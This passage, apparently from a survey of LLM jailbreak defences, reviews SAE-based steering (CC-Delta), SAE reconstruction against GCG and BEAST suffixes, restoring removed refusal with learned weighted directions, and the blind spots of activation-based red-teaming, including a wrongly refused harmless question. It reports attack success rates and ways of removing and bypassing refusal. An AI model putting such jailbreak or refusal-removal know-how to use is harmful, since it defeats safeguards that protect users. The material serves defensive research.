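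Features that make poor targets for an attacker's search may still be useful to a defender. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, compared the SAE features of a harmful request on its own with those of the same words inside a jailbreak template. They selected the features that the template changed most consistently and used steering to push them back. If d₁ to dₙ are the directions of the selected features and Δ₁ to Δₙ the average changes to undo, the activation x becomes

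x′ = x + α(Δ₁d₁ + Δ₂d₂ + … + Δₙdₙ)

where α sets the strength. Everything in the brackets is fixed in advance, so the model only has to add one vector and doesn't need the SAE while it runs. The method, called CC-Delta, is therefore ordinary steering with a more careful choice of direction.

Across four models and thirteen attacks, CC-Delta gave more safety for the same loss of ability than steering with a plain difference of averages. CC-Delta selected its features using only five templates, yet it also worked against requests that a language model had reworded. Strong protection often took tens or hundreds of features, and as protection increased, the models became worse at following ordinary instructions. LAT reached a higher level of safety on three of the four models, but its strength can't be adjusted afterwards.

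Circuit breakers scored poorly on fluency in the same tests, with almost none on three of the models. But Assogba and colleagues measured fluency on replies to harmful requests, where circuit breakers are meant to disrupt the model's output, so the scores are weak evidence of how such a model answers ordinary questions.

The thirteenth attack was PAIR, which Assogba and colleagues call adaptive because it revises its prompts in response to the target's replies. But PAIR uses no knowledge of the defence, and the other twelve attacks weren't redesigned to defeat it, so CC-Delta has not yet been tested against an adaptive attack in the strict sense.

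Saiyed and colleagues came closer to such a test. They replaced the activation at one layer with its SAE reconstruction, which keeps only what a few features can express, and let GCG compute its gradients through the SAE. Across six models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, the median success rate fell from 55% to 19% for GCG and from 19% to 10% for BEAST. According to the paper's main text, these attacks were optimised against the defended models, but according to a figure caption, the suffixes were carried over from the undefended ones, which would be a much easier test for the defence. Measurements of the search suggest that the SAE did make optimisation harder. On an 8B Llama model, GCG's loss was 31% higher with the SAE, and its gradients changed less from one step to the next.

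SAEs that discarded more gave more protection. On Gemma 2 9B, suffixes from the undefended model succeeded 77% of the time without an SAE, 21% with one that kept about 310 active features, and 1% with one that kept 11. The layer mattered too. An SAE at layer 5 stopped nearly all of these suffixes, but the model then gave harmful replies to 12% of requests with no suffix. With an SAE at layer 35, the suffixes still worked 51% of the time.

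Saiyed and colleagues also tripled the number of GCG steps and conclude that longer optimisation alone doesn't easily bypass the defence. Their evidence is that suffixes optimised against the undefended models worked no better on the defended ones after the longer search. A harder test would be to optimise suffixes for longer against the defended models and try them on those same models. The paper reports only how well such suffixes worked on the undefended models, where success on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 24% to 64%. The SAE helped much less against ready-made jailbreak prompts, lowering the average success rate from 23% to 16% by one judge and from 45% to 41% by another.

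An attacker who adapts to a defence that reads activations can often defeat it, so tests with unadapted attacks tend to overstate the protection.

### Restoring refusal with a learned direction

The method that Evseev and colleagues used to remove refusal can also restore it. The usual refusal direction gives every harmful prompt equal weight. WRDO (weighted refusal direction optimisation) calculates a separate direction rᵢ for each of 128 harmful prompts, by subtracting the harmless average from its activation, and learns how much weight wᵢ to give each one:

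r(w) = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) / ‖w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ‖

A defender can search for weights that make the model's replies as safe as possible according to a judge, then strengthen the resulting direction instead of removing it. Evseev and colleagues tried this on a public version of Llama 3.1 8B from which someone else had removed refusal by an unknown method. Before this defence, the model gave harmful replies to about 85% of harmful requests. At the strongest setting, the learned directions reduced this to between 1% and 2%, while the ordinary refusal direction only reduced it to 63%.

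This could help a company that wants to host a modified model whose history it doesn't know. It won't help against people who removed refusal on purpose, since they won't restore it. The test used plain harmful requests, so it doesn't show that the repaired model resists jailbreaks. A model that refused everything, or wrote nonsense, would score just as well, and the ability tests cover only the models from which the researchers removed refusal, not the repaired ones. In those tests, one version of WRDO at its strongest setting cut Qwen3 8B's score on school mathematics from 84% to almost zero. Anyone using the defence would need to check for similar damage.

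### What an internal search can't find

A search guided by activations finds only failures that show up in the signal it uses. Suppose a developer looks for harmless questions that a model wrongly refuses by searching for wordings that project beyond the halfway point of 1.5 in the two-dimensional example. The Python question in Finnish might have the activation (−3, 4), which projects to only 1.4. If the model refuses it because of a part of the activation at right angles to the refusal direction, the search will miss it. Asking the question in Finnish and reading the reply would reveal the refusal.

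ReFAT had a similar blind spot. Some GCG suffixes still jailbroke the trained Llama model, and Yu and colleagues noticed that these often made it reply in another language or in colloquial English. They had calculated the refusal direction from standard English instructions, so the training gave the model little practice at refusing outside that setting. They recommend using more varied instructions, but developers can only include the kinds of variation they think of.

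Strong black-box attacks depend less on such choices. An attacker model can change the language, the framing or the whole task without anyone deciding beforehand which direction in the activations matters, and the judge evaluates the model's written output. These attacks also test the model under the conditions most outside attackers face. If a developer finds no failures with a probe, the model may be safe or the probe may be measuring the wrong thing. A successful black-box attack shows that the model is not safe.

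Che and colleagues found statistical support for combining methods. For each of their 65 models, they used the results of a few attacks to try to predict the worst result that any other prompt attack would achieve. With four prompt attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77. When they could also choose tampering attacks, it rose to 0.83, and the best sets of predictors usually included several families of attack.
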